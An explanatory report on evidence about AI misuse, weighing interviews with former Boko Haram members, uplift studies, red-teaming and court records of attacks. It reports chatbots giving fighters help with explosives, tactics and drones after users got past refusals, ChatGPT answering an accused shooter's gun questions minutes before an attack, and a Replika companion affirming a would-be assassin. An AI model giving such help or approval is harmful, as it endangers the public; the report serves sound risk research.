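# What Real Malicious Users Show About AI Misuse, Compared With Uplift Studies and Red-Teaming

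## What would one need to know to judge the risk of AI misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by planning an attack, writing malicious software or running a fraud. Some researchers, along with police forces and AI companies, document what real offenders have done with AI. This field evidence consists of interviews, court records, forum posts and investigators' findings. Other researchers run controlled tests of what AI could do for offenders, with volunteers or hired experts standing in for them.

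In 2026, accounts from real malicious users and results from an uplift study seemed to disagree. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. They described practical gains from chatbots, including stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. Among those who had AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

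Both findings can be true. The fighters' armed organisation was making bombs before it had chatbots, while most of the trial's participants were undergraduates with a different and probably harder task. The fighters were also comparing their group's past with its present, and much besides AI may have changed in between. The trial compared similar people with and without AI over the same weeks. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, as HSToday notes, and does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Estimating how much harm AI adds overall requires several more quantities and some vocabulary.

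### Terms

A threat actor is a person, group or state agency that intends to cause harm and may use AI to do so. The term covers both a lone teenager and a military intelligence service, so applying a finding about one to the other requires a reason to think it holds for both.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available means, such as a search engine. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability from model assistance, relative to public tools alone. The comparison is with what would have happened had the person not used the model. If a fraudster gets a fluent German letter from a chatbot, and a translation website would have taken ten minutes longer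 to produce the same letter, the uplift is ten minutes, however many victims the letter fools.

The choice of counterfactual can determine how much risk a model appears to add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses threat actors who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. That suits a question about AI as a whole, but a company deciding whether to release one more chatbot faces a narrower question, since the people it worries about may already have another model on their laptops. The new chatbot could give them large uplift compared with a search engine but none compared with the model they already have.

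A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters or account bans. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives a system a hazardous request plainly and then in altered form, for instance as role-play or in an encoding. It measures the jailbreak's effect as the drop in safe behaviour between the two.

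Safeguards are less effective for an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone with enough computing power to run and alter. A closed model stays on servers where its provider can monitor use and ban users. Both kinds can be trained to refuse requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models, for example by training the model further. The person who does this also escapes the provider's oversight.

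A controlled uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not, as the laboratory trial did. Red-teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary to see whether it gives harmful help.

### From attempts to harm

Risk, in the sense that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses, combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. For AI misuse it helps to split the likelihood further, into a chain:

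Added harm ≈ N × a × g × d × L

- N is the number of attempts that threat actors make in a year.
- a is the share of those attempts in which they use AI.
- g is the share of the AI-using attempts in which the model gives usable help.
- d is the change in the chance of success that this help brings, measured against the counterfactual.
- L is the harm that one successful attempt does.

Here is the chain with invented numbers. Threat actors make 1,000 attempts in a year and use AI in 300 of them. In 120 of the 300, they get help they can use. That help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which adds 1.2 successes, and each success kills five people. AI use therefore leads to 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 5 = 6 additional deaths a year.

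Safeguards work mainly by lowering g, and jailbreaks raise it again. Wrong answers also lower g because they are useless. An attacker who trusts a wrong answer may do worse than one who never asked, in which case d is negative.

Because the links multiply, a striking figure for one of them is not enough to judge the overall risk. If every attacker in the example used AI, added deaths would rise from 6 to 20. If usable help raised the chance of success by ten points instead of one, added deaths would rise from 6 to 60. If the help made no difference to the chance of success, AI would add no deaths even if every attacker used it.

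The fourth link, d, is harder to judge than it looks, because an attack usually has several steps and all of them have to work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model a cyberattack by estimating the chance that each necessary step succeeds, given success in the step before, and multiplying these chances. For example, an attack with three steps whose chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 (again, invented numbers) succeeds 2.5% of the time. If a chatbot raises the chance of the first step from 0.5 to 0.9, the total rises to 4.5%, but if it instead raises the last step from 0.1 to 0.5, the total rises to 12.5%. Either attacker could truthfully tell an interviewer that AI had helped a great deal with one step, yet d is five times as large for the one who got help with the hardest step.

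Averages can also mislead when types of attacker differ. Suppose that individuals make 900 of the 1,000 attempts and kill two people when they succeed, while organised groups make the other 100 and kill 32. If both succeed equally often, the average successful attack still kills five. But if groups take up AI faster and make 60 of the 120 attempts with usable help, the added deaths come to 0.01 × (60 × 32 + 60 × 2), or about 20 instead of 6, even though all five averages are unchanged. Running the chain separately for each type of actor avoids this error. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does so for lone attackers who might start an epidemic. He separates people with doctorates in laboratory biology, of whom he estimates about 150,000 worldwide have the money to try, from about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.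 The same d would add far more deaths in the second population if its members were even roughly as willing to attack, but Righetti assumes that they are much less willing.

### What the chain leaves out

The chain holds the number of attempts and the harm of each fixed, but AI may change both. Murray and colleagues let AI affect all four factors in their models: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success, from "volume uplift", more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. The chain includes only efficacy uplift, as d.

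Righetti builds his own, longer chain, with separate factors for success in the laboratory, success in the field and the share of capable people who would try. He concentrates on how AI might raise the success rates, but notes that it could also strengthen attackers' motivation or make bioterrorism more salient. In his scenario with more capable AI, the share of science and engineering graduates who would try in a given year doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, while the share for biology doctorates does not change. These figures are judgements about events with almost no precedent, and he rates the evidence for this factor as low.

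This omission can matter more than everything else in the estimate. If 5% of attempts in the invented example succeed without AI, there are already 250 deaths a year, and the chain raises the total to 256. If AI also leads people to attempt 10% more attacks, the total is about 282. If each success is also 10% deadlier, it is about 310. The added harm has then grown from 6 deaths a year to 60, and nearly all of it comes from the number of attempts and the deaths per success, which an experiment on the chance of success holds constant by design. For fraud and other crimes that an offender can easily repeat, AI may well matter most by increasing the number of attempts. For an attack that needs months of laboratory work, the chance of success is the more natural place to look first.

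### What each method can reach

No method covers the whole chain. Field evidence has two persistent problems. One is the denominator, because a count of known cases gives a rate only when divided by the total number of attempts or users. Fifty court cases in which the defendant had consulted a chatbot could be fifty out of sixty or fifty out of five thousand, and the value of a would differ between the two.

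The other problem is selection bias, which arises when the cases one can see differ systematically from those one cannot. Police know mainly about the attackers they catch. If AI helps some people avoid arrest, court records will understate how much it helps attackers. The same records will overstate how common AI use is if saved chats make convictions easier. Interviewers meet only people who left a group, survived and agreed to talk. Collecting more cases of the same kind does not remove the bias. It may help to check a claim against independent sources or another kind of evidence, which is called triangulation.

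| Method | What it can inform | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with former members or offenders | Whether and how a group used AI (a); what its users found helpful (g) | The number of attempts elsewhere (N); the counterfactual, and so d |
| Court records | AI use and the help obtained in particular cases (a, g); the harm done (L) | Attempts nobody detected (N); usually d |
| Forum studies | Interest in AI, and users' complaints and recommendations (a, some g) | Whether posters act on what they write; d and L |
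| Company investigations | Requests and replies on the company's own service (a, g) | Use of rival or open-weight models; N, and often what the user did next (d, L) |
| Controlled uplift studies | The change in success for the people and tasks in the study (d, mixed with g) | How many threat actors exist and use AI (N, a); L |
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined user can get harmful help (an outer limit on g) | How many real users manage it; N, a, d and L |

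AI and security companies publish threat reports, which describe the malicious use their investigations have found. These companies can read what threat actors actually wrote, which hardly anyone else can, but only for the accounts that their own detection has flagged. A company may also know its total number of users, but the denominator of *a* is the number of threat actors, including those who use other models or none.

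A red-teamer who extracts one dangerous answer has shown that the model can give it. Gupta and colleagues value such existence proofs, but hold that by themselves they give no stable basis for deciding whether a model systematically helps a population of non-experts. They also hold that a controlled study is hard to interpret unless researchers state in advance whom the participants represent, what the model is compared with and how large an effect would count. Even then, the study may lack external validity, meaning that its results may not hold for other people, tasks and settings. For example, a student who works on the task only during study sessions may be a poor stand-in for someone who has a cause, money and associates to ask for help.

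The table entry is "mixed with g" because a trial normally counts everyone who had the model, including those who got nothing useful out of it. The difference it finds is therefore already g multiplied by d, and multiplying by g again in the chain would count the same failures twice. Including those people also makes the measured effect small. With the invented numbers, it is 0.4 × 0.01, or four extra successes per thousand people. If 5% succeed without AI, researchers would need nearly 50,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Hong and colleagues had 76 in one arm and 77 in the other, enough to detect a large effect on novices but far too few to detect one this small.

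## What did former Boko Haram members say about using AI, and how reliable is it?

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s and now has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State (ISIS) network, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). Conflict involving the insurgency has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Juelich's study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, covers both factions and takes its title from a former commander. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it on 10 July 2026.

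Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with the 27 former members. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last active in 2024. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to open up.

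News accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 dates the most recent to mid-2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, published at the same time as the study, places them in the past year.

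The sources mostly agree on dates once the dates of the interviews are separated from the dates of the events described in them. In a podcast, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that her interviews "cover" 2023 to about mid-2025, meaning the period when the events took place. A report by the news agency AFP, eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, adds that the accounts run from 2023 through 2024 and that only one man could speak about 2025. Someone who was still fighting in 2024 could not have been interviewed as a former member in 2023. Juelich most likely interviewed people in 2025 and 2026 about what they had done between 2023 and mid-2025, mostly in 2024. They were therefore recalling events from up to three years earlier, and the chatbots they had used were at least a year old when the study appeared.

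### What the former members described

The interviewees named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The groups apparently wrote to them mostly in English and Arabic.

Much of their AI use involved weapons. Both factions take a lot of their equipment from soldiers and military bases. When fighters captured an unfamiliar weapon, they used to ask contacts elsewhere in the network, then wait for a reply or a visit from a trainer. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that fighters now bring the weapon back to camp, where commanders look it up with a chatbot. Former members also described asking for help with explosive devices and with tactics before an attack, for adjustments during it, and afterwards for an explanation of what had gone wrong.

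HSToday quotes a former fighter who said his group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned with a chatbot's help that sending 20 was sometimes better. Part of that gain comes simply from sending fewer men, because a party of 20 cannot lose 60. He also spoke of better coordination, but his account leaves out how much the smaller attacks achieved. Losing fewer men could still make the group more dangerous over time, since survivors can fight again.

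Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives taught the faction to use AI. They described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander remembered dozens of men around a big screen, where he saw OpenAI's logo for the first time (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). The trainers brought laptops, helped with accounts and stayed available for questions. Former JAS members said their faction was also trained, through different jihadist contacts.

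Both factions then set up their own AI units of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the members were trusted men from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Only mid-ranking and senior commanders could use the chatbots. The leaders already restricted phones and internet access in much the same way, because they keep their foot soldiers partly by coercion and do not trust them. Foot soldiers sent their questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back.

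The chatbots refused some requests, but interviewees said that trained users could often get past the refusals, and that foreign trainers helped when they could not. Wrong answers were another problem, and one interviewee said they sometimes still had to "supplement with our brain". Some men died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, though Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the men carried them out badly. Former members saw their own lack of technical expertise as the main limitation.

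Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons. Leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach, and disagreed more about releasing one than about acquiring it. Neither faction has obtained chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and their use of AI remains conventional. Juelich treats the interest as a warning and thinks chemical weapons are the more realistic danger for now. The testimony is somewhat indirect evidence of intent, because a mid-level commander may know of a debate among the leaders only from hearsay. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University who took part in the same podcast, worries more about groups that start with scientific skill, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked Tokyo with sarin in 1995.

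Earlier assessments had described much more limited use of AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, called African terrorist groups' use of it "emerging, with little sophistication". Juelich attributes the difference to researchers having studied what they could see, which was propaganda and supporters' online discussion of AI. A commander who uses AI to look up a captured weapon leaves no trace on public channels, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about it.

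### The motorcycles and the trench

The story from the study that newspapers retold most often also shows how hard it is to tell from testimony what would have happened without AI. ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base and could not get over the defensive trench around it. *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* (Ndagi, 2026) quotes a former commander who told Juelich, "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges." The fighters told a chatbot what motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave them a series of steps. Mechanics made the motorcycles faster. The riders dug practice trenches and filled them with broken glass and fire, according to *The handler was the app*, an essay on the study by former US State Department official Dexter Ingram. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot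 for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. At the next attack, the riders got across.

The chatbot contributed the series of steps. The idea came from a film and the faster machines came from mechanics. The organisation supplied riders and was prepared to lose most of them. In the chain from attempts to harm, links *a* and *g* held in this case because the fighters used AI and got help they could use. The missing link is *d*, the difference the help made to their chance of success.

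To estimate how much the chatbot helped, we would need to know what the fighters would have done without it. They might have found the same advice in stunt riders' videos, asked a mechanic who had raced motorcycles, or learned by practicing jumps. They might also have found another way over the trench or attacked a base that had none. The commander's account fits equally well whether the chatbot saved them a week or gave them the whole capability.

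Even honest and accurate testimony can mislead about how much a chatbot helped. Suppose 100 groups face such an obstacle, and 60 would get past it without a chatbot and 80 with one. If all 100 use a chatbot, 80 succeed, and all 80 can truthfully say that they asked AI, followed the steps and got past the obstacle. Yet 60 of those 80, or three quarters, would have succeeded anyway. They may not realize this, because they never saw what would have happened without the chatbot.

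The training deaths also make it harder to judge how reliable the chatbot's advice was. If the 26 men were all who tried, about seven in ten died. Another interviewee told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but this group had the chatbot's advice and still went through lethal trial and error. The riders may have died because of bad advice, bad riding, or the fire and glass. The advice was not necessarily worthless, since perhaps none of them would have made the jump without it. If another unit had practised the same jump without a chatbot, its losses would give at least a rough baseline.

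### How good are the witnesses?

How reliable former members are depends on the question. *Is Education Haram?*, by Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues, used 18 interviews and group conversations with former members of the insurgency to ask how far disenchantment with Western education had led people to join. People who joined are among the best sources on that question. Juelich's interviewees are about as reliable on who trained them, who had access to the laptops, and what happened to foot soldiers' questions after they asked them. They are much less reliable on how much stronger a chatbot made a bomb, which would be difficult to establish even by examining the bomb.

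People tend to remember that something striking happened better than they remember when it happened or what came before it. An error of six months hardly matters to the claim that foreign trainers came, but it matters a great deal to the claim that AI improved the explosives, because the improvement has to come after the advice. The list of chatbots allows one small check on the interviewees' memory. DeepSeek became widely known outside China only in January 2025, whereas most of the accounts stop at the end of 2024. An interviewee who left in 2024 and names DeepSeek may have been an early user, since earlier versions existed, or he may have added a name he heard later. Juelich saw most people more than once, and some of them many times, so she could go over their accounts again and look for contradictions. This helps to catch invented stories, but it works less well for honest mistakes,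 which people can repeat consistently.

Interviewees also had reasons to exaggerate some things and understate others. A man who knows that a researcher has come to ask about AI may exaggerate its role in his story, to be helpful or to seem important. Saying that the better bombs came from AI or a foreign trainer also shifts some of the blame from the person who built them. But anyone who describes his work on explosives is admitting to serious crimes, and he may still have relatives or friends in the group. The same person could well understate his own role while exaggerating what the group could do.

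The former members' accounts are more credible because they include failures. People who only wanted to impress would have little reason to mention the wrong answers, the fatal experiments and the eighteen dead riders, although some might recount a disaster because it makes a good story. Juelich has also worked on the movement for a decade and knows the ranks, places and feuds of both factions, so it would be hard to mislead Juelich about how a unit was organised. That knowledge helps less with technical claims, such as whether a particular chatbot answer would really have improved a device.

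The 27 interviewees are a tiny share of those who have left the insurgency. In April 2026, 744 people completed a single round of Nigeria's rehabilitation programme, according to allAfrica. But if the access rules were as strict as the interviewees say, few of the 744 would have known much about the group's use of AI. The units had five to 20 people each, so the regular users may have been few enough for 27 well-placed interviewees to be a fair share of those who knew. The sample is therefore more useful for describing how the units worked than its size suggests. It can't be used to estimate the share of Boko Haram's attacks that involved AI, because a researcher on this subject will seek out people who know about AI.

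It is hard to guess whether selection bias makes the interviews understate or overstate what the units could do. Leaders presumably watched their trusted AI staff closely, so the most skilled users may have been the least able to leave, and the interviews would then understate the units' abilities. But the interviews also exclude the men killed by bad advice, which would make the units seem more capable than they were.

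Agreement among interviewees is stronger evidence when they learned of something separately. Thirty people who attended the same training session could all confirm that it happened, but if the trainer told them there that AI had improved bombs elsewhere, their agreement on that point would rest on his claim alone. The access rules make this problem worse, because everyone below the middle ranks heard a chatbot's answers only through a commander or a unit member, and could mistake a commander's own idea for the chatbot's. The mix of ranks and specialisms among the interviewees makes their agreement more credible, as does their coming from two enemy factions. When members of both describe outside training, special units and restricted access, a shared script is unlikely, though similar rumours could still have reached both factions.

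The accounts of foreign trainers bear on an old debate among specialists over whether Boko Haram is mainly local or strongly influenced from abroad. *A Response to Jacob Zenn on Boko Haram and al-Qa‘ida* (Higazi, Kendhammer and colleagues, 2018) criticised an article by Zenn as part of that debate. Readers who think the movement is mainly local may suspect that the interviewees exaggerated the trainers' importance. But several interviewees described training sessions they had attended, which is stronger evidence than an inference from the group's propaganda or declared loyalties.

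The evidence is weakest on whether AI caused any gain in the group's capabilities. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that there are many confounding variables, so it is hard to say AI was the cause even when a group visibly becomes more powerful. One such variable is who serves in the AI units. A bomb-maker who builds a better bomb after consulting a chatbot also used his own experience to ask the question, choose among the answers and build the bomb. Foreign trainers who explained chatbots may also have taught other things during the same visit.

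The account of drones is the closest the testimony comes to comparing AI with other sources of help. Interviewees told Juelich that ISWAP had experimented with arming drones for a long time, had searched the internet and had received foreign help, and that specific answers from AI finally let it master the technique. This is better evidence of uplift than the trench story, because the group had already tried the obvious alternatives and they had not been enough. But people tend to credit whatever they tried last, and after months or years of failed experiments the group may have been close to succeeding anyway. It would help to know how many questions it still had when it turned to AI, and how long it had been stuck on them.

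Part of the confusion over the study comes from the word "uplift". ASIS International says the study's findings indicate uplift, which it explains as an improvement in capabilities or outcomes without significantly more resources. This compares the group with its own past, so a group can improve a great deal even if AI adds little to what other tools would have given it. ASIS International also quotes Juelich's statement in the study that parallel improvements enabled complex operations that no single enhancement would have made possible. That statement compares the combined improvements with any one of them, not AI with no AI, so it need not conflict with her disclaimer about otherwise impossible attacks.

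Chat logs would settle some of this by showing what someone asked and when, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the answer was any good. But fighters who fled are unlikely to have brought the unit's laptop, and Ingram rightly describes the study as field testimony without forensic evidence. Other records could confirm parts of the stories. Criminologists often check what offenders say about past crimes against police files, and fighters' stories about a raid on a military base could similarly be checked against survivors' testimony, army reports and press coverage. These sources could establish that motorcycles crossed a trench on a certain day, but not where the riders learned to do it.

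Other people in the region could add to what former fighters say. *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025), a report by the German peace research institute BICC, found that community members, traditional leaders, officials and international actors differ significantly in their views on how to deal with people who leave armed groups. That finding concerns reintegration rather than technology, but it is a reason not to take any one group's account of the conflict as complete. Soldiers who faced both the large attacks and the later small ones would know things about them that former fighters do not.

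Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research on jihadists' use of AI. Because that research did not start from Juelich's interviews, his agreement lends some support to the general picture, but it doesn't verify any particular story. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), he describes AI as a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. He also argues that it lets groups test tactics without having to try them out, a claim that the trench example fits poorly.

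Klein sees no reason to think that other groups would use AI differently, but Bacon's research in Somalia suggests that the pace of adoption depends on a group's circumstances, even if its eventual uses turn out the same. Al-Shabaab, the jihadist group there, seems to her somewhat behind what Juelich found in Nigeria. American air strikes have made its leaders wary of phones and the internet, and the group is already learning to use drones, which makes it harder to absorb a second new technology. Bacon puts the gains from AI at 5 or 10%, perhaps 20%, in some activities of some organisations, but this is an expert's impression and nobody has measured the gains. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

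Juelich agrees that the gains are mostly gradual so far, but she thinks people find this more reassuring than they should. Small improvements can add up until a group can solve a problem it couldn't solve before. Whether a capability counts as new also depends on the point of comparison. Armed drones were already used in battle elsewhere when ISWAP acquired them, but they were new to ISWAP and to the people it attacked.

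### Consent and protection

Taking part in a study like this can be dangerous for the interviewees. Former comrades may punish them for talking, and the state may prosecute them for what they admit. Their neighbours may not want them back, whether or not they take part. One resident of Borno state told DW that former fighters should live somewhere other than the communities they had attacked.

Valid consent is difficult to get under these conditions. A former fighter whose release, or whose place in a rehabilitation programme, depends on officials may feel that he cannot refuse an interview, or may expect a reward for giving one. Either belief undermines his consent and gives him a motive to say what he thinks the interviewer wants. The researcher therefore has to convince him that he won't be punished for refusing or rewarded for cooperating. Long acquaintance helps with that, but people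 may tell a researcher they trust more than is safe for them, so they need a chance to withdraw statements afterwards. They also need to know beforehand when the researcher would break confidentiality, for instance if they reveal an attack that is still being prepared.

Leaving out names gives limited protection when the groups are so small. If an AI unit had eight members and one of them repaired guns, the other seven would recognize him from the description "a former gun specialist in an AI unit". To protect him, a researcher may have to leave his role, the place and the date vague, but outsiders would need those details to check his story. The dangerous subject matter also makes the accounts harder to check. Publishing the questions and answers about explosives would let experts judge how useful the help was, but it would also give that help to anyone who read them.

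Organizations that already hold sensitive records could confidentially check some of what interviewees say. Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication, according to The New York Times. Companies can search their logs for user accounts and requests that match an interviewee's description. But they may also pass what they find to the police, so interviewees ought to know in advance if details of what they say will go to these companies. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that such interviews are imperfect alone but could become very valuable when combined with what companies and intelligence agencies know.

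### How the companies replied

OpenAI answered that its policies prohibit terrorist and violent extremist activity, that its systems refuse requests to build weapons, and that it can disable accounts and work with law enforcement. Anthropic pointed to its automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and said that no single company could counter these threats alone. Both companies described what their safeguards are for, but the former members described getting past them. In the statements Washington Examiner reports, neither company disputes that Boko Haram used its products.

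The companies also said that some of the advice was dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate purposes too. Nearly everyone who asks how to jump a motorcycle over a gap has a harmless reason, so a model that refused to answer would turn away many stunt riders and stop very few fighters. It could tell them apart only if it knew who was asking. Juelich accepts this argument for motorcycles but not for explosives, where she told AFP that safeguards should have worked and did not.

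The companies also say that their safeguards have improved since the events in the study. This may well be true, and the interviews cannot refute it, because Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. She replies that people can still jailbreak the newest models, that trained networks share the methods that work, and that strong safeguards at one provider achieve little while others remain weak. She bases these arguments on evidence other than her interviews.

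The models have also become far more capable over the same period, so any help that still gets past the safeguards is more useful. The testimony from 2024 therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such a group could get from AI at the end of 2026.

Google's reply is the only one of the three that contradicts the former members on substance. Its spokesman Karl Ryan told The New York Times that the company's technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". How much weight this deserves depends on what the experts reviewed. If they found the group's actual exchanges with Gemini, they had better evidence than the interviews offer, but if they read only the study's descriptions of those exchanges, they were relying on what former members remembered of the answers.

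Google can speak only for Gemini, one of six chatbots that the interviewees named. An answer with too little detail to help a beginner may also be enough for an experienced bomb-maker, and both factions had put bomb-makers in charge of questioning the chatbots.

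## What do court records and police investigations show about individual attackers?

When police investigate an attack by one person, they can often read the attacker's conversation with a chatbot, whereas former fighters can only describe what they remember asking. The police can also see when each message was sent, and so learn whether the advice came before or after the decision to attack. Outsiders seldom get to read as much of the conversation as the police do.

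### How a conversation becomes evidence

Police usually look for a suspect's chats with an AI model first on the suspect's phone or computer. If the chats have been deleted, police can demand the account's records from the AI company, which in the United States generally requires a warrant. Sometimes the company volunteers information. After a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025, OpenAI identified an account that it believed was the suspect's and told the police, according to Mother Jones (2026). If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has records of the chats, so police can find them only on the device.

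Prosecutors choose what to show a court. A charging document only has to justify the charge, and a few damning questions are enough to do that. Trial exhibits are also selective. The FSU suspect exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT, according to prosecutors' records described by News4JAX (2026), but just over 200 AI messages, less than 2% of that total, were in evidence, according to court filings cited in NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Prosecutors have no reason to present harmless questions, such as those about video games, so someone who saw only the exhibits could not tell how much of the conversation concerned violence.

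The model's replies are the part most often missing from the public record. A defendant's questions about how to commit a crime help prove intent whether the chatbot answered or refused, but uplift depends on the replies. Courts may also withhold replies that would be dangerous to publish. Companies sometimes describe what their model wrote, but a company that expects lawsuits has an interest in making the replies sound harmless.

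### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle met a masked 19-year-old, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was holding a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. Chail later pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in custody after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence. Chail had created a companion called Sarai in the Replika app and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) dates many of the exchanges and describes the chatbot's replies, which makes this the best-documented of the older cases.

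Chail seems to have wanted approval more than practical help. He told the chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if it thought he was mad, it said no. Three days before Christmas he wondered about acting earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Two psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him.

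The chatbot could have had only a limited effect on Chail's plan, because he had begun planning before he used it. The judge found that he had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. According to his journal, Sarai, his Replika chatbot, told him that his target would be at a castle. He could also have learned this from Buckingham Palace, which announced five days before Christmas that the Queen would be staying at Windsor.

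Sarai may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December it had replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, decided that he was not a killer and walked up to the officers. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the judge accepted that this was why he gave up the plan. Chail drew on both the chatbot's agreeable replies about the assassination and its protective replies about him. It did little or nothing for his chance of success (*d* in the chain from attempts to harm), but it may have made an attempt more likely at first and less likely later.

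### Two explosions in 2025

In January 2025, a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Mother Jones reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and evading surveillance. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. He died, so there was no criminal trial where lawyers could have tested OpenAI's account.

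OpenAI concedes that the chatbot answered, but argues that the attacker could have found the same facts elsewhere. That is quite likely, given his military training. But a public fact can still take hours to find or be hard to recognize as the right one, and a chatbot that puts scattered facts together saves some of that work. The chatbot's most likely effect in Las Vegas was to save him time, though nobody outside the investigation can say how much.

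Four months later, a man died setting off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying the bomber with chemicals. An FBI affidavit in Park's case alleged that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. That allegation identifies the subject of his questions but gives little basis for judging the answers. Park died in custody in June 2025, before trial. If the charge against him was right, the bomber also had a human supplier, and materials are usually harder to get than information about them.

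Sometimes the only evidence of AI use is the suspect's word. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) mentions a man whom New York police arrested in June 2025 for throwing a homemade explosive onto subway tracks. He claimed he had "used AI" to help make it.

### The Florida State University shooting

The FSU case is unusual because both sides of the conversation became public before the trial. Local broadcasters obtained the transcripts from the state attorney's office. Phoenix Ikner, then a student at the university, is accused of killing two people and wounding five near the student union on 17 April 2025. PBS reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

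Over about a year, the user of the account asked ChatGPT about loneliness, history, religion, exercise and suicide. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a counsellor and a crisis hotline. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that in March 2025 the questions turned to terrorism and earlier school shootings. In April the user asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and how many victims it usually took to get media attention. The user then asked about guns, and later about when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT gave detailed replies. Mother Jones quotes a comparison of the chat log with the police timeline, which found that the last question came about three minutes before the first shot. The user asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and ChatGPT explained how to do it.

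Most of these answers probably changed little. A student can see for himself when the student union is busy, for example. The answer about the shotgun could have made a real difference, even though the information was easy to find, because it came when the gunman needed it. Without it, he might have found a video a few minutes later or used the handgun that investigators say he also carried, but he might also have given up or been noticed. The answers about publicity could have strengthened his wish to attack without improving his ability to do so.

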